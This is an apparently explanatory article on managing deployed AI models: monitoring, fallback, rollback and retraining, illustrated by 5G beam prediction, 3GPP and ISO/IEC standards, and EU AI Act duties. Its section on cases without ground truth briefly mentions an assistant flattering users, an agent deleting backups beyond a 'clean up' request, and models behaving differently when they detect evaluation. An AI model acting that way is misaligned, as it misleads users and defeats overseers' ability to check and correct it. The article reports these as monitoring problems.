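# Lifecycle management of deployed AI systems: data collection, monitoring, fallback and update

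## What can change after an AI model goes into service

Lifecycle management is the work of collecting data, monitoring how well a deployed AI model performs, handing its task to something safer when it performs badly, and eventually training a replacement. This work is necessary because a model that passes its tests before release can still perform badly later, even if nobody has altered it.

An AI model is a program whose rule comes from data rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Inference applies the trained model to new input to produce an output. The deployed system also includes the sensors or databases that supply the input, the code that formats it, the threshold above which an output triggers an action, and the people or programs that act on the output. Any of these other parts can change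 while the model stays the same.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Tests before release cover only the inputs that someone thought to collect. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that developers run most of these tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. AI systems also tend to give varying outputs for the same input, so one good test result does not guarantee that the next user will get a good one.

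Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if a company that runs a spam filter starts to receive mail in Portuguese, the inputs have changed, and the filter may have no useful rule for them. If a phrase that used to appear only in fraud starts to appear in ordinary bank letters, the correct answer for the same input has changed, and the filter's old rule is now wrong. More varied training data might have prevented the first problem, but it could not have prevented the second, because the new correct answers did not exist at the time of training.

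Some changes come from inside the deployed system. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a company that replaces its old product numbers with new ones. During the transition the model receives both, and for some products it continues to rely on the old number. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's outputs for those products get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed. Fixing an input can cause the same problem. If a signal had a calibration error during training, the model has probably fitted itself to the error, and silently correcting the signal will make its outputs worse.

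### One model through the whole loop

A mobile base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams that point in different directions, and it has to find the best beam for each phone. Suppose it has 64 beams. (The numbers in this example are illustrative unless a source is cited.) Traditionally, the station sends a test signal on each beam in turn, and the phone measures them all and reports the strongest. According to *Digital Twin-Assisted Fast Beam Alignment for mmWave MIMO Networks* (2026), this full sweep is certain to find the best beam while radio conditions stay the same. But more beams require more measurements, and when conditions change quickly the result can be out of date by the time it arrives. Jayaweera, Bonfante and colleagues (2024) note in *5G-Advanced AI/ML Beam Management* that the sweep also drains the phone's battery.

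So the phone measures only 16 beams, and a model on the phone predicts which of the 64 is best. *Beam-STeP* (2026) includes a test with the same proportion, 16 probes against a full sweep of 64. 3GPP is the international partnership that writes the standard for 5G radio networks. Part of that standard, *38.300 v19.3.0*, supports this kind of prediction, with the model either on the phone or in the network.

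3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a working draft from the study that preceded the standard, collects simulation results for models that see a quarter of the beams. Nine contributors reported that the model picked the single best beam 70 to 80% of the time, another nine reported 80 to 90%, seven more than 90%, and one about 60%. Without a model, choosing the strongest of the measured quarter was right about 25% of the time, as expected if every beam is equally likely to be the best. The simulations assumed measurements without error, so real phones would probably do worse. However, picking the wrong beam often lowers the data rate only slightly. In the one contribution that reported it, choosing the strongest measured beam still delivered 89% of the average data rate achieved by measuring every beam. Three contributors reported 96 to 99% for the models.

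For example, a phone measures 16 signal strengths, the model predicts beam 37, and the station uses that beam. Usually nobody learns whether that was the best choice, but at every twentieth prediction the network has the phone measure all 64 beams. These measurements provide the ground truth, the correct answer used to check the model's output. If beam 37 is the strongest, the prediction counts as a hit.

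Checks reduce the number of measurements saved. Nineteen predictions at 16 measurements each and one full sweep at 64 take 368 measurements, which is 29% of the 1,280 needed for twenty full sweeps. With a check at every second prediction, the share would rise to 62.5%.

The network counts the model's hits over the last 20 checks. The count is about 17 while the model fits its surroundings. Then a new building goes up, and the best beam for phones in one street is now 41. The 16 readings may look much as they did before, so the model still outputs 37. The share of hits drops to a half, and the count eventually falls below 12, the level below which the operator's rule says the phone must stop using the model.

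The management function monitors a model and decides whether to keep it, switch to another, turn it off or request retraining. Under 3GPP's 38.300 standard, the network makes this decision even for a model that runs on the phone. The phone sends the network either its measurements or a score it calculates from them.

The network selects fallback, which means handing the task to a trusted alternative, in this case the non-AI full sweep. The phone goes back to measuring all 64 beams, so each decision takes four times as many measurements.

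The other options are switching, rollback and update. Switching turns off the active model and turns on another that is already available for the same task, perhaps one for denser streets. Rollback returns to a version of the model that was validated and in service before. It is the natural remedy when a new version has caused the problem, but it would not help here because the older version was also trained before the building existed. The phone needs an update, which changes the model's parameters or structure, or replaces the model with a newer version.

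The fallback also supplies training data. Each full sweep provides one training example by pairing 16 readings with the beam that proved best. A phone whose own model needs training may also request suitable measurements, if the network permits it. Under 3GPP's rules, the network can end the collection at any point. The developers train the model on the new examples, test it on sweeps they held back, and release it. The phone then returns to measuring 16 beams, and the checks start again.

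A model can be poorly suited to its conditions even when its quality score does not fall. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, simulated a related task, in which a model compresses the phone's report on its radio channel. They moved a model trained for small city cells into an area of large cells. Switching to a model for large cells improved the quality score by about 10%. Yet the score can go up after such a move even if the old model stays in place, because the channel in large cells is simpler. An alarm triggered only by a drop in the score would then not go off. Monitoring therefore needs a separate check of the model's applicability, which is whether its training conditions match the conditions in which it is about to be used.

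### Each step takes time

The sequence has four steps: someone or something observes how the model is performing, decides that it should be taken out of service, and sends the command, and then the change takes effect. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, calls the last step actuation and treats all four as using up one limited period of time, which begins when the problem becomes detectable and ends when a correction can no longer do much good.

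In the beam example, if the phone makes a prediction every tenth of a second, a check comes every two seconds. When the true hit rate falls from 85% to 50%, the running count loses an average of 0.35 hits per check, so it takes about 15 checks, or 30 seconds, to fall from 17 to below 12. In that time the model makes 300 predictions, half of which miss. Counting over fewer checks would make the alarm quicker, but a short run of chance misses would then also trigger it. The 30 seconds cover only observation and decision, and the command still has to reach the phone and the phone has to change its procedure.

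Kumar used a simple control loop, standing in for a radio cell, to simulate how delay affects a correction. Each of 150 AI controllers of widely varying quality took over from a trusted controller just as conditions changed. Kumar added up how far, and for how long, service fell short of the promised level. The average shortfall was 47.0 when the new controller took over for good. An automatic rollback, triggered when performance crossed a threshold, cut it to 20.5. A gentler method, which mixed the two controllers' outputs and reduced the new controller's share at signs of instability, cut it to 7.6.

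Next, Kumar delayed only the corrective commands. With a delay of five control steps, the shortfall under rollback rose back to 46.3, almost as bad as with no correction. Mixing did better at the same delay, with a shortfall of 35.0, but this reached 44.4 when the delay was 40 steps. The steps have no length in milliseconds, so these figures can't be used to set a deadline for a real network. But the fact that rollback lost nearly all of its value within five steps, even though the decision was still correct, makes it hard to treat speed as a detail to tune afterwards.

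Some actions are more urgent than others. Huang and colleagues separate a fast loop close to the radio, which keeps, switches or turns off a model or falls back, from a slow loop that retrains, validates and replaces models. For beam prediction, the draft 3GPP study reports that inference data typically have to arrive within a few milliseconds and monitoring data within tens of milliseconds to a few seconds, while training data can take minutes, hours or days. The fast loop can only use options the slow loop has prepared, so there is nothing to switch or fall back to if nobody has kept an older version or a working non-AI procedure.

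### From DevOps to MLOps

Engineers monitored software in service long before modern AI. According to Rao and colleagues, by 2008 the software field was settling on a set of practices called DevOps, short for development operations. DevOps aimed to maintain quality from writing a program through to running it, with automated tests built in early. MLOps later brought automated monitoring to machine-learning systems.

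The 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues explains why such systems need looking after. All ten authors worked at Google and wrote from experience with live systems there. They borrowed the term "technical debt", which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term cost of moving fast in software. They complained that teams could build and release a machine-learning system fairly quickly and cheaply, but then found it difficult and expensive to maintain.

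Part of the reason was the amount of surrounding code. They wrote that machine learning might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, with the rest there to move data in and out. The deeper reason was a principle they named "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers alter one input, the weight the model gives to all the others may shift, so they can't improve one part in isolation. A hand-set threshold, such as the score above which a filter treats a message as spam, may stop being valid once the model has trained on new data.

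Their remedy was live monitoring with an automated response, since waiting for a person to answer an alert is unreliable when time is short. The paper reports experience and does not measure the cost of maintenance, and they conceded that technical debt has no strict metric. Still, the beam example has the paper's main elements, which are a changing world, continuous checks and a quick automatic reaction.

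Firms have since proposed successors such as LLMOps, for language models, and AgentOps, for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. Rao and colleagues caution that tools inherited from DevOps and MLOps cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need.

### When no measurement gives the answer

The beam model is easy to manage in one respect, because the phone can measure all 64 beams and find out whether the prediction was right. When an AI assistant warmly praises a user's business plan, no measurement can show whether the plan is good or the assistant is flattering the user. Satisfaction ratings could rise as the flattery gets worse, because the user may well be pleased. Rao and colleagues list this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, among the problems that appeared after deployment.

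Suppose someone asks an agent to clean up a project folder, and it also deletes the old backups. The log records every deletion but not what the person meant by "clean up", which determines whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

Both concern how a model behaves across many inputs, and there is no single correct answer to compare that behaviour with. The four steps still apply, but observation now requires a person or another model to judge what happened, and that judgement can be wrong too. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in a test than in service, whereas the strongest beam is the same whether or not anyone is checking.

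## How standards and laws divide the work

In the beam example, the phone ran the model, the network evaluated its performance, and developers elsewhere trained the replacement. Different companies are usually involved: one makes the phone, another may make its radio chip, a third builds the base station, and an operator runs the network. They rarely show each other how their models work, so they have to agree in advance who does which job and what information to share. 3GPP has published the most detailed division of this kind. The standards bodies ISO and IEC describe the life of an AI system in more general terms, and the European Union's AI Act makes some of these jobs legal duties.

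### Five functions and nine flows

3GPP issues its standards in numbered releases. For Release 18, it studied AI on the radio link between phone and base station but did not yet standardise it. The official record of 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022) dates the approved report, version 18.0.0, to January 2024. The framework described here follows the November 2023 working draft. By then the group that wrote this part had declared its work complete, though delegates were still arguing about wording in the margins.

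3GPP's framework divides the work around a deployed model into five lifecycle functions, connected by nine flows. Data collection gathers measurements and passes them on. Model training trains, validates and tests models, and model storage keeps the finished ones. Inference runs a model on new input. Management monitors the results and controls what runs.

| From | To | What passes | In the beam example |
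|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Model training | Training data | Full sweeps, each paired with its 16 readings |
| Data collection | Management | Monitoring data | The full sweep at every twentieth prediction |
| Data collection | Inference | Inference data | The 16 readings |
| Inference | Management | Inference output | "Beam 37" |
| Management | Inference | An instruction to select, activate, deactivate or switch, or to fall back | "Stop predicting and sweep all 64 beams" |
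| Management | Model training | Performance feedback or a retraining request | The falling count of hits |
| Management | Model storage | A request to deliver a model | A request for the model for denser streets |
| Model training | Model storage | A trained or updated model | The model trained on the new sweeps |
| Model storage | Inference | The model itself | The new model, on its way to the phone |

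Management needs both the model's output and monitoring data to judge whether the model is right. If the model predicts beam 37 and a full sweep finds that beam 41 is the strongest, comparing the two shows that the prediction was wrong. Neither result shows this on its own, so a system that logs its outputs but collects no monitoring data can't judge the model.

Management can request retraining, but no flow from training back to management signals that the new model is ready. The finished model goes to storage, and management has to get this information another way.

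Model storage is the vaguest of the five. In 3GPP's draft, it is a reference point for describing messages, and the draft does not restrict where anyone keeps a model. If a chip maker stores its phone models on its own server, the network may never handle training or storage.

In August 2023 the delegates agreed on a starting point for which equipment would perform each function. A beam model on the phone would be trained there or on a phone-side server outside the mobile network. Inference would run on the phone, and either the phone or the base station could monitor it. For a beam model in the network, the base station could perform all the functions, though the operator's maintenance system could also train and deliver the model. A model that works out a phone's position might instead belong to the network's location server.

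The framework covers only AI that the phone and the network coordinate. A phone maker can put a model inside the phone and exchange no AI-related messages with the network, which 3GPP classifies as the "no collaboration" level. The network then has no AI function to switch off and could detect only a change in the phone's performance.

### Managing a feature or managing a model

When the phone and the network cooperate, the network can manage the phone's model in two ways, which differ in how much information the network has about the model.

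The network can manage by functionality, which means turning a feature on or off. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), a change request for the Release 19 standard, defines a functionality as an inference configuration or a set of parameters related to inference. In the beam example, the configuration would be roughly "predict the best of these 64 beams from those 16". The network can activate that configuration, deactivate it, switch to another or order a fallback without needing to identify the model that makes the prediction. The phone might hold three models for the job and switch between them without notifying the network.

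The alternative is to manage by model identifier. The two sides first register a model, either in advance or over the radio link when one of them requests it. The network can then activate, deactivate or switch that model. The registration may also tie the model to what 3GPP calls additional conditions. These are assumptions the developers made in training, such as the type of site or the dataset, that are not in the phone's ordinary list of capabilities.

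Suppose the phone maker installs a new version overnight and the hit rate falls. A network that manages by functionality can detect the fall and turn the feature off, but it can't detect the version change or command the phone to restore the old version. The phone maker knows about the new version but may not know the hit rate, because the base station can do the counting. A network that manages by identifier can connect the fall to the new version and command the phone to return to the old one, if it is still available.

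That advantage depends on what the identifier refers to, and 3GPP's groups did not fully agree on this. One group assumed that identifiers would be globally unique, partly so that testers could certify each retrained version separately. Another left open whether they would be unique and allowed "logical" identifiers, for which the company decides which actual model or models each one refers to. If a retrained model can keep its old identifier, the network gets little more information about model changes than it did with functionalities.

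For some models, such information is hard to do without. The channel-report model that Huang and colleagues studied has two halves. The phone's half compresses the report and the base station's half reconstructs it, so the halves have to match. If only one side updates its half, the reconstruction may fail even though each half works well with its old counterpart. Companies submitted at least six proposals to 3GPP for ensuring that the halves match. Several used an identifier for one or both halves, others used one for the dataset or training session, and one left the matter to private engineering between the companies. According to the draft, these procedures could disclose which vendor made the model.

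3GPP's Release 19 standard avoids most of this difficulty. It covers beam management, positioning and the prediction of channel state information, which describes how the radio signal changes on its way to the phone. It does not include the two-part compression model. It allows channel prediction only with a model on the phone, under much the same procedures as for beam management, which work at the level of functionalities.

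This arrangement makes sense for the companies because they can keep their model designs private and update them freely. But it makes things harder for anyone who later has to find out why service got worse, since the base station's record includes which feature was active but need not identify the model behind it.

### Who gives the order

The Release 18 study considered several options for who decides that a phone's model should stop. The network could decide from its own monitoring. The phone could ask to stop the model, and the network could accept or refuse. The network could define a triggering event in advance and let the phone act when it happened. Or the phone could decide by itself, with or without reporting to the network afterwards.

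Making the decision on the phone saves a round trip, but it makes planning harder for the network because many phones might change their behaviour at once, for different reasons. Release 19 gives the decision to the network, as assumed in the beam example. When the model is in the network, 3GPP has the base station calculate the performance figures itself. The phone supplies measurements but is not notified of the base station's decisions, including whether a model or an ordinary procedure chose its beam.

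The phone, unlike the base station, has information about whether its model still suits the conditions. Under 3GPP's Release 19 rules, if an active functionality stops being applicable, the phone notifies the base station, which "should deactivate or release" the functionality. The phone does not turn it off by itself. 3GPP's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for obligations. On a strict reading, the base station could therefore ignore the notice without breaking a rule, and the phone would go on using a model that it had already reported as unsuitable.

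The rules for turning a function on are less strict. If the base station has asked for periodic reports, the phone activates an applicable functionality without a separate order once it has reported that it can do so. The base station still decides when to stop it.

The round trip matters less when other steps take much longer. The Release 18 draft puts the radio transmission of one such notice at about 20 milliseconds. In the beam example, the network took about 30 seconds to detect the new building, so the messages would add almost nothing. Kumar's simulations are more relevant where the fault develops within a few control steps. In them, a short delay in the corrective command removed nearly all the benefit of a rollback. A badly chosen beam also weakens the radio link that carries both the notice and the command, a risk that timing figures leave out.

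Responsibility also moves at a handover, when the phone passes from one base station to the next, so a dozen base stations may manage a phone on a train in an hour. After a handover, the phone reports to the new base station which functionalities are applicable. The old base station can send some of this information ahead.

### The operator's slower loop

A base station can switch a model off with one command. Retraining the model, testing the replacement and loading it belong to the slow loop and involve more parties. For AI inside the network, 3GPP covers these tasks in a separate specification, TS 28.105, written by the working group that standardises how operators manage their networks.

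Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who took part in that work, describe four phases: training, emulation, deployment and inference. Emulation, which operators may skip, means running the model in an imitation of the network before using it in the real one. Deployment means loading the model into the function that will use it. The group began in Release 17 with a general way to manage training. Its study for Release 18 produced more than 40 use cases across all four phases.

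TS 28.105 describes the work as services that a producer provides to a consumer. The consumer might be the operator's management system, and the producer an equipment vendor's training function. The consumer can request retraining, or set a policy under which the producer retrains the model when performance falls below a threshold. It can also request tests and emulation, control model loading, and turn inference on or off. It can restrict a model without removing it by limiting the range of values that inference may output. One of the services notifies the consumer when a new model is available, a message that the nine flows in the radio study lack.

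The producer has considerable discretion over training. According to iTecSpec's *AI/ML management use cases and requirements*, a copy of the Release 17 text, the consumer may offer its own training data, but the producer examines the data, may use all, some or none of it, and may add other data. For example, an operator that sees a model fail on one street can send the vendor measurements from that street but can't make the vendor train on them. The producer may also start retraining without a request, for instance after evaluating the model's performance or receiving new data.

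The specification takes trade secrets into account, because a vendor whose equipment runs another vendor's model may learn how the model works and copy it. Yao and colleagues explain that their group therefore chose to manage an "ML entity", which is either the model itself or a container with the model and descriptive information about it. The operator can load, test and stop the entity without opening it. The same reasoning applies to functionalities on the phone, and so does the drawback that whoever manages the system controls when the model runs but has little insight into why it errs.

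The slow and fast loops overlap because both can turn inference on and off, so a base station and the operator's management system could send conflicting commands for the same function. The group had seen the problem, and its list of use cases includes aligning the AI capabilities in the radio and core networks with those in the management system. The core network connects the base stations to one another and to the internet. According to Lin, Release 17 also split this network's analytics into one function for inference and another for training.

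ETSI published version 19.3.0 of TS 28.105, *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), in October 2025. Al-Kanani and Yao (2025), in *AI/ML Management*, listed five phases, because testing had become separate from training, and described further work planned for Release 20. ZTE and NEC, in a proposal to 3GPP (2025), complained that the specification left out the general procedures for taking a model from training through testing and deployment to inference. The two companies had a reason to stress the gap, since they were arguing for their own addition, but a catalogue of services doesn't show an engineer what order to use them in.

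3GPP's groups also use the same words for different things. According to a comparison drafted by 3GPP, the network-management group uses "ML model" to mean a manageable representation of an algorithm, with the algorithm itself proprietary and outside the standard, while the radio group uses it to mean the algorithm. 3GPP's draft *TR 22.850* (December 2025) has separate entries on model identifiers for five working groups. An operator tracing a faulty model through its network may have to match the identifiers used by different groups.

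Some questions from Release 18 are still listed for study. In a related draft, 3GPP asks the radio groups to settle whether model identification is necessary, how to collect training data for models on phones, and whether model transfer needs its own standard.

### Stages that the telecom standards leave out

3GPP's functions begin after the decision to build a model and don't cover its retirement. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), covers both. Its life cycle starts with inception, when an organisation decides what problem to solve and whether AI is suitable for it. Design and development follow, then verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A system that keeps learning in service also needs continuous validation. The last two stages are re-evaluation and retirement.

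Re-evaluation has no real counterpart in the radio framework. The management function checks whether the beam model still picks good beams. Re-evaluation determines whether the operator still has any use for a beam model, given its current goals and the cost of the alternatives, so a model that passes every performance check can still fail re-evaluation.

ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes* (2023), describes processes rather than stages, which suits teams that do several things at once. It takes most of these processes from older standards for systems and software engineering, adapting many of the processes to AI. It also adds three specific to AI: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. It calls the end of a system's life "disposal".

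Retiring a model requires moving users to another procedure, deciding which data to delete and which records to keep, and finding the other programs that still depend on the model's output. Release 19 covers only a small part of this work. A phone keeps each inference configuration it receives until the base station releases it, and the model file may well stay on the phone after that.

Neither ISO/IEC document, in turn, makes switching or fallback a separate stage or process, while in 3GPP's framework they are the main things that management does. This is probably because the ISO/IEC documents are meant to help organisations plan when to review a project and when to close it down, whereas 3GPP's framework is meant to ensure that machines from different makers exchange the right messages when a prediction goes wrong.

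### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

A standard can assign a job without making anyone legally answerable for neglecting it. The EU AI Act (2024) adds legal liability, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery. The beam model is probably not high-risk. The Act does list safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a poor beam usually slows a connection without endangering anyone.

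The firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is the provider, the party that makes the system available. The employer that uses the program in its own work is the deployer.

Article 12 requires that the program be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, follow the program's operation and notice substantial modifications. The Act largely leaves the provider to work out which events to record. It sets minimum contents only for records of remote biometric identification, which must include, for example, the period of each use and the input that led to a match.

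Article 19 requires the provider to keep whichever of these logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. If the employer runs the program on its own servers, the provider may have no logs. Six months is also a short time for detecting bias against older applicants, which may take more than one hiring season to show in the data.

Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the program's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the program's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Much of that data has to come from deployers, but the Act requires them to inform the provider "where relevant" and does not specify how much they must share. Phone makers and networks are in a similar position, since one side knows the version and the other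 sees the results, but 3GPP specifies the message used to share that information.

Suppose the employer finds that the program puts nearly everyone over fifty at the bottom. If the employer has reason to think that using the program as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The Act sets no numerical threshold, unlike the operator's rule of 12 hits in 20, so the employer has to judge when its suspicion is strong enough. These articles also don't require a fallback, and Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. An employer that has kept no other way of sorting applications will find suspension expensive and may therefore hesitate.

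Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its program does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting back the copies that deployers already have, taking them out of service or disabling them. Bringing a program into compliance usually means updating it, and the other options are ways of stopping its supply or use. The Act does not mention rolling back to an earlier version, but doing so would presumably satisfy it if that version complied.

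Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the ranking program could fall into the last category. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

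The same article also requires the provider, during its investigation, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining or patching the system at once, as engineers tend to do after an incident, could destroy the evidence. Switching the program off and keeping a copy of the exact version would stop the harm and preserve what investigators need. The rule therefore favours organisations that know exactly which version was running, information that management by functionality does not give the network.

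None of these duties yet binds providers or deployers of high-risk systems. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July. That law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody can therefore say yet how authorities will read phrases such as "reason to consider".

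Providers have also had to wait for detail on monitoring. Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan, and the original Act required the European Commission to adopt a template for it by 2 February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the Omnibus, to replace the binding template with guidance. Providers would still have to write a plan, but guidance would give them more freedom to choose what to measure and make their plans harder to compare.

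### When the weights are public

All of these arrangements depend on somebody still being able to reach the model, which is no longer the case when a developer publishes the weights, the learned parameters that anyone can copy and run.

The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not a system that its provider places on the market as high-risk. If the ranking program comes with public weights and an open licence, its provider must still have a monitoring plan, take corrective action and report incidents. But the provider can do less, because it has no logs from copies on other people's servers and learns about failures only if users write in. It can stop offering the old version, publish a corrected one and warn the deployers it knows about, but it can't disable copies that others already have. Because Article 20 requires appropriate action, a provider that took these steps might well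 have met its duty even while the faulty version kept running.

More often, a developer publishes a general-purpose language model and another firm builds the hiring tool on top of it. The firm that markets the tool as its own is the provider of the high-risk system and takes on the duties in Articles 12, 19, 20, 72 and 73. It can withdraw its tool, but it may know little about how the underlying model came to behave as it does. The model's developer has separate, lighter duties. The Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must track and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

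The people who run a public model therefore hold most of the power to stop it. An employer with its own copy is a deployer and must suspend use when it sees a risk. A private person who runs the same model for non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and so has no duty to monitor it or stop using it. The base station's command to deactivate works because the phone must stay connected to the network to be useful. A downloaded model needs no such connection, so a developer who finds a fault has no way to send the command.

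## Data collection

When a deployed model stays connected to the companies responsible for it, the data collection function can supply all three data streams in 3GPP's framework, which are for training, inference and monitoring. The same measurements can serve more than one purpose, as the full sweeps do in the beam example. But the purposes differ in how quickly the data must arrive and which cases the data must include.

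### Deadlines and samples

3GPP's draft from the Release 18 study sets no latency requirement for collecting offline training data. In offline training, developers gather a dataset and train the model before putting it to use, so a sweep that arrives a few days late is just as useful. Inference and monitoring data do have a latency requirement when they come from another party. If the phone runs the model, its 16 readings stay on the phone and no reporting deadline applies, but if the base station runs it, the readings have to cross the radio link while they still describe where the phone is. Online training, in which a model learns continuously from new samples, would also need data quickly, but the delegates gave it a low priority.

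3GPP's *RAN2 inputs to TR 38.843* (2025), a proposed revision of the study, compares the existing ways for a phone to send measurements. The fastest report carries less than 3,840 bits and lacks the security protection that the slower messages have. A slower kind carries up to about 9 kilobytes, and the phone can send it every 120 milliseconds to 30 minutes. If each signal strength takes 7 bits, the fast report has room for eight full sweeps and the slow one for about 160. The phone can therefore hold training data and send it later in bulk, using the slower, better-protected reports.

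The Release 19 standard takes this slower route for beam models in the network. According to 3GPP, the phone logs measurements, either periodically or when a set event occurs, and delivers them later. It stops measuring when its memory is full. If its battery is low, it can tell the base station, which should then release it from the task. These rules limit the load on the phone, but they also affect which data are collected. A phone that fills its memory on the morning train may record nothing in the afternoon, and phones with low batteries drop out.

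Developers can partly correct for such gaps in training data by collecting extra examples of rare conditions. Doing the same with monitoring data would distort the measured accuracy. Suppose the beam model is right 85% of the time in the street and 45% of the time in tunnels, and 5% of its predictions happen in tunnels. Its true accuracy is 83%. If half of the checks came from tunnels, the network would calculate 65% and might turn off a model that was working well nearly everywhere.

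### What a record has to hold

For each use of the data, the 3GPP draft considers four kinds of content: the model's input, the ground truth, the quality of the data, and information for sorting records by the conditions in which the phone made them. A complete beam record would hold the 16 readings, the strongest beam from a full sweep, an estimate of how reliable the measurements were, and the time, site and beam configuration.

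The last two items are easy to leave out. If noise in a sweep makes beam 36 look stronger than beam 37, a correct prediction of beam 37 will count as a miss unless the record includes a quality estimate. If the operator re-aimed its antennas in March, the same 16 readings can correspond to one best beam in February and another in April. Developers who can't tell the two sets of records apart will train the model on contradictory answers.

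Companies are reluctant to share the conditions, because details such as the shape of a beam can reveal how they designed their equipment. One compromise in the draft is an identifier that marks records collected under the same conditions without describing those conditions. The phone maker could then keep February's records separate from April's without learning what the operator had changed.

The companies also have to agree on who may see the data. Training data for a phone's own model could go straight from the phone to its maker's server. The mobile operator would then have no AI-specific control over the transfer and no standard way to read the contents. The data could instead pass through the operator's core network or management system, which would let the operator start and stop the transfer and, if 3GPP standardised the format, read the data. As of the 2025 proposal, 3GPP's radio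 group had not decided whether phone makers should be able to hide some or all of the contents.

### What the correct answer costs

To check a beam prediction fully, the phone has to make the measurements the model was meant to avoid. The 3GPP draft includes a check that takes one measurement instead of 64. The phone measures only the predicted beam and compares its strength with the strength the model predicted. This check can't show whether another beam would have been stronger, and it works only if the model predicts strengths as well as beams.

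Sometimes the party that needs ground-truth data has to get it from another party. Kontes, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking AI/ML for Air Interface in Wireless Networks*, give the example of a model on the phone that works out the phone's position. To train or check it, the phone maker needs true positions, which the network has to provide. A beam model in the base station instead depends on data from the phone, since only the phone can measure how strongly each beam arrives.

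This dependence is a risk because, as Kontes and colleagues point out, a malicious phone could report false performance figures that the network could not easily detect. The network could instead request the phone's individual predictions and calculate the figures itself, but someone who collects enough predictions may be able to copy the model.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer research institute and Nokia suggest saving effort by collecting data only when something triggers it, such as an abrupt change in performance. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't measure the saving. Triggered collection would be a good source of training examples from unfamiliar surroundings, but it would be a poor choice as the only source of monitoring data, for the same reason as the tunnel checks, and a slow decline might never set off the trigger. The network would still need some checks at fixed or random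 times.

### When the answer arrives late or never

A bank that uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a three-year loan has to wait up to three years to find out whether they did. By then, its complete records describe people who borrowed under earlier economic conditions.

A default rate calculated before most loans have settled is misleading. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans, of which 80 will eventually default. After six months, 12 borrowers have defaulted and 8 have repaid early. If the bank counts only these 20 settled loans, the default rate is 60%. If it treats every loan not yet in default as good, the rate is 1.2%. The true rate is 8%. A more useful early measure is the share of borrowers who miss a payment within six months, compared with the same share for loans from earlier years. A difference can be a sign that something has changed, although some people who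 miss a payment go on to repay in full.

The bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the model predicts that 600 will repay and 400 will default. The bank lends to the 600, and 540 of them repay, so the model appears to be 90% accurate. If 240 of the 400 refused applicants would also have repaid, the model was right about only 160 of them, and its accuracy over all 1,000 applicants is 70%. If 380 of the 400 would have defaulted, its accuracy is 92%, and the bank's records are the same in both cases.

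The bank could find out by lending to a random 40 of the 400. If 16 of them defaulted, it would estimate that the model was right for about 40% of refused applicants, and so for about 70% of all applicants. Because a sample of 40 is small, the plausible range for the overall figure would be about 64% to 76%. The bank would also lose money on the 16 bad loans. A hospital could hardly run the same experiment, because it would have to send home patients whom a model had flagged as seriously ill.

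Selective labels can also make the next model worse. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, lists "degenerate feedback loops" among the causes of failure in machine-learning systems. If the bank retrains only on people it lent to, it will never get evidence that a group the old model wrongly refused would repay, and the new model may go on refusing that group.

The beam model has a mild version of this problem. Between checks, the phone may measure the strength of its chosen beam but not of the beams it passed over. The sweep at every twentieth prediction provides the missing data, as the 40 random loans did, but with much less sacrifice.

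### What a language model service records

A company that runs a chatbot can collect a vast number of inputs and outputs but has very little ground truth. Its conversation logs can hold what the user wrote, what the model answered, the time and the model version. Engineers can use these logs even without knowing the correct answers, for instance by replaying old requests to test a new model version.

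Ratings measure users' opinions of the system's responses more directly, but only for users who choose to give them. If the company trains the system on these ratings, the system may also produce more of the flattery that pleased those users.

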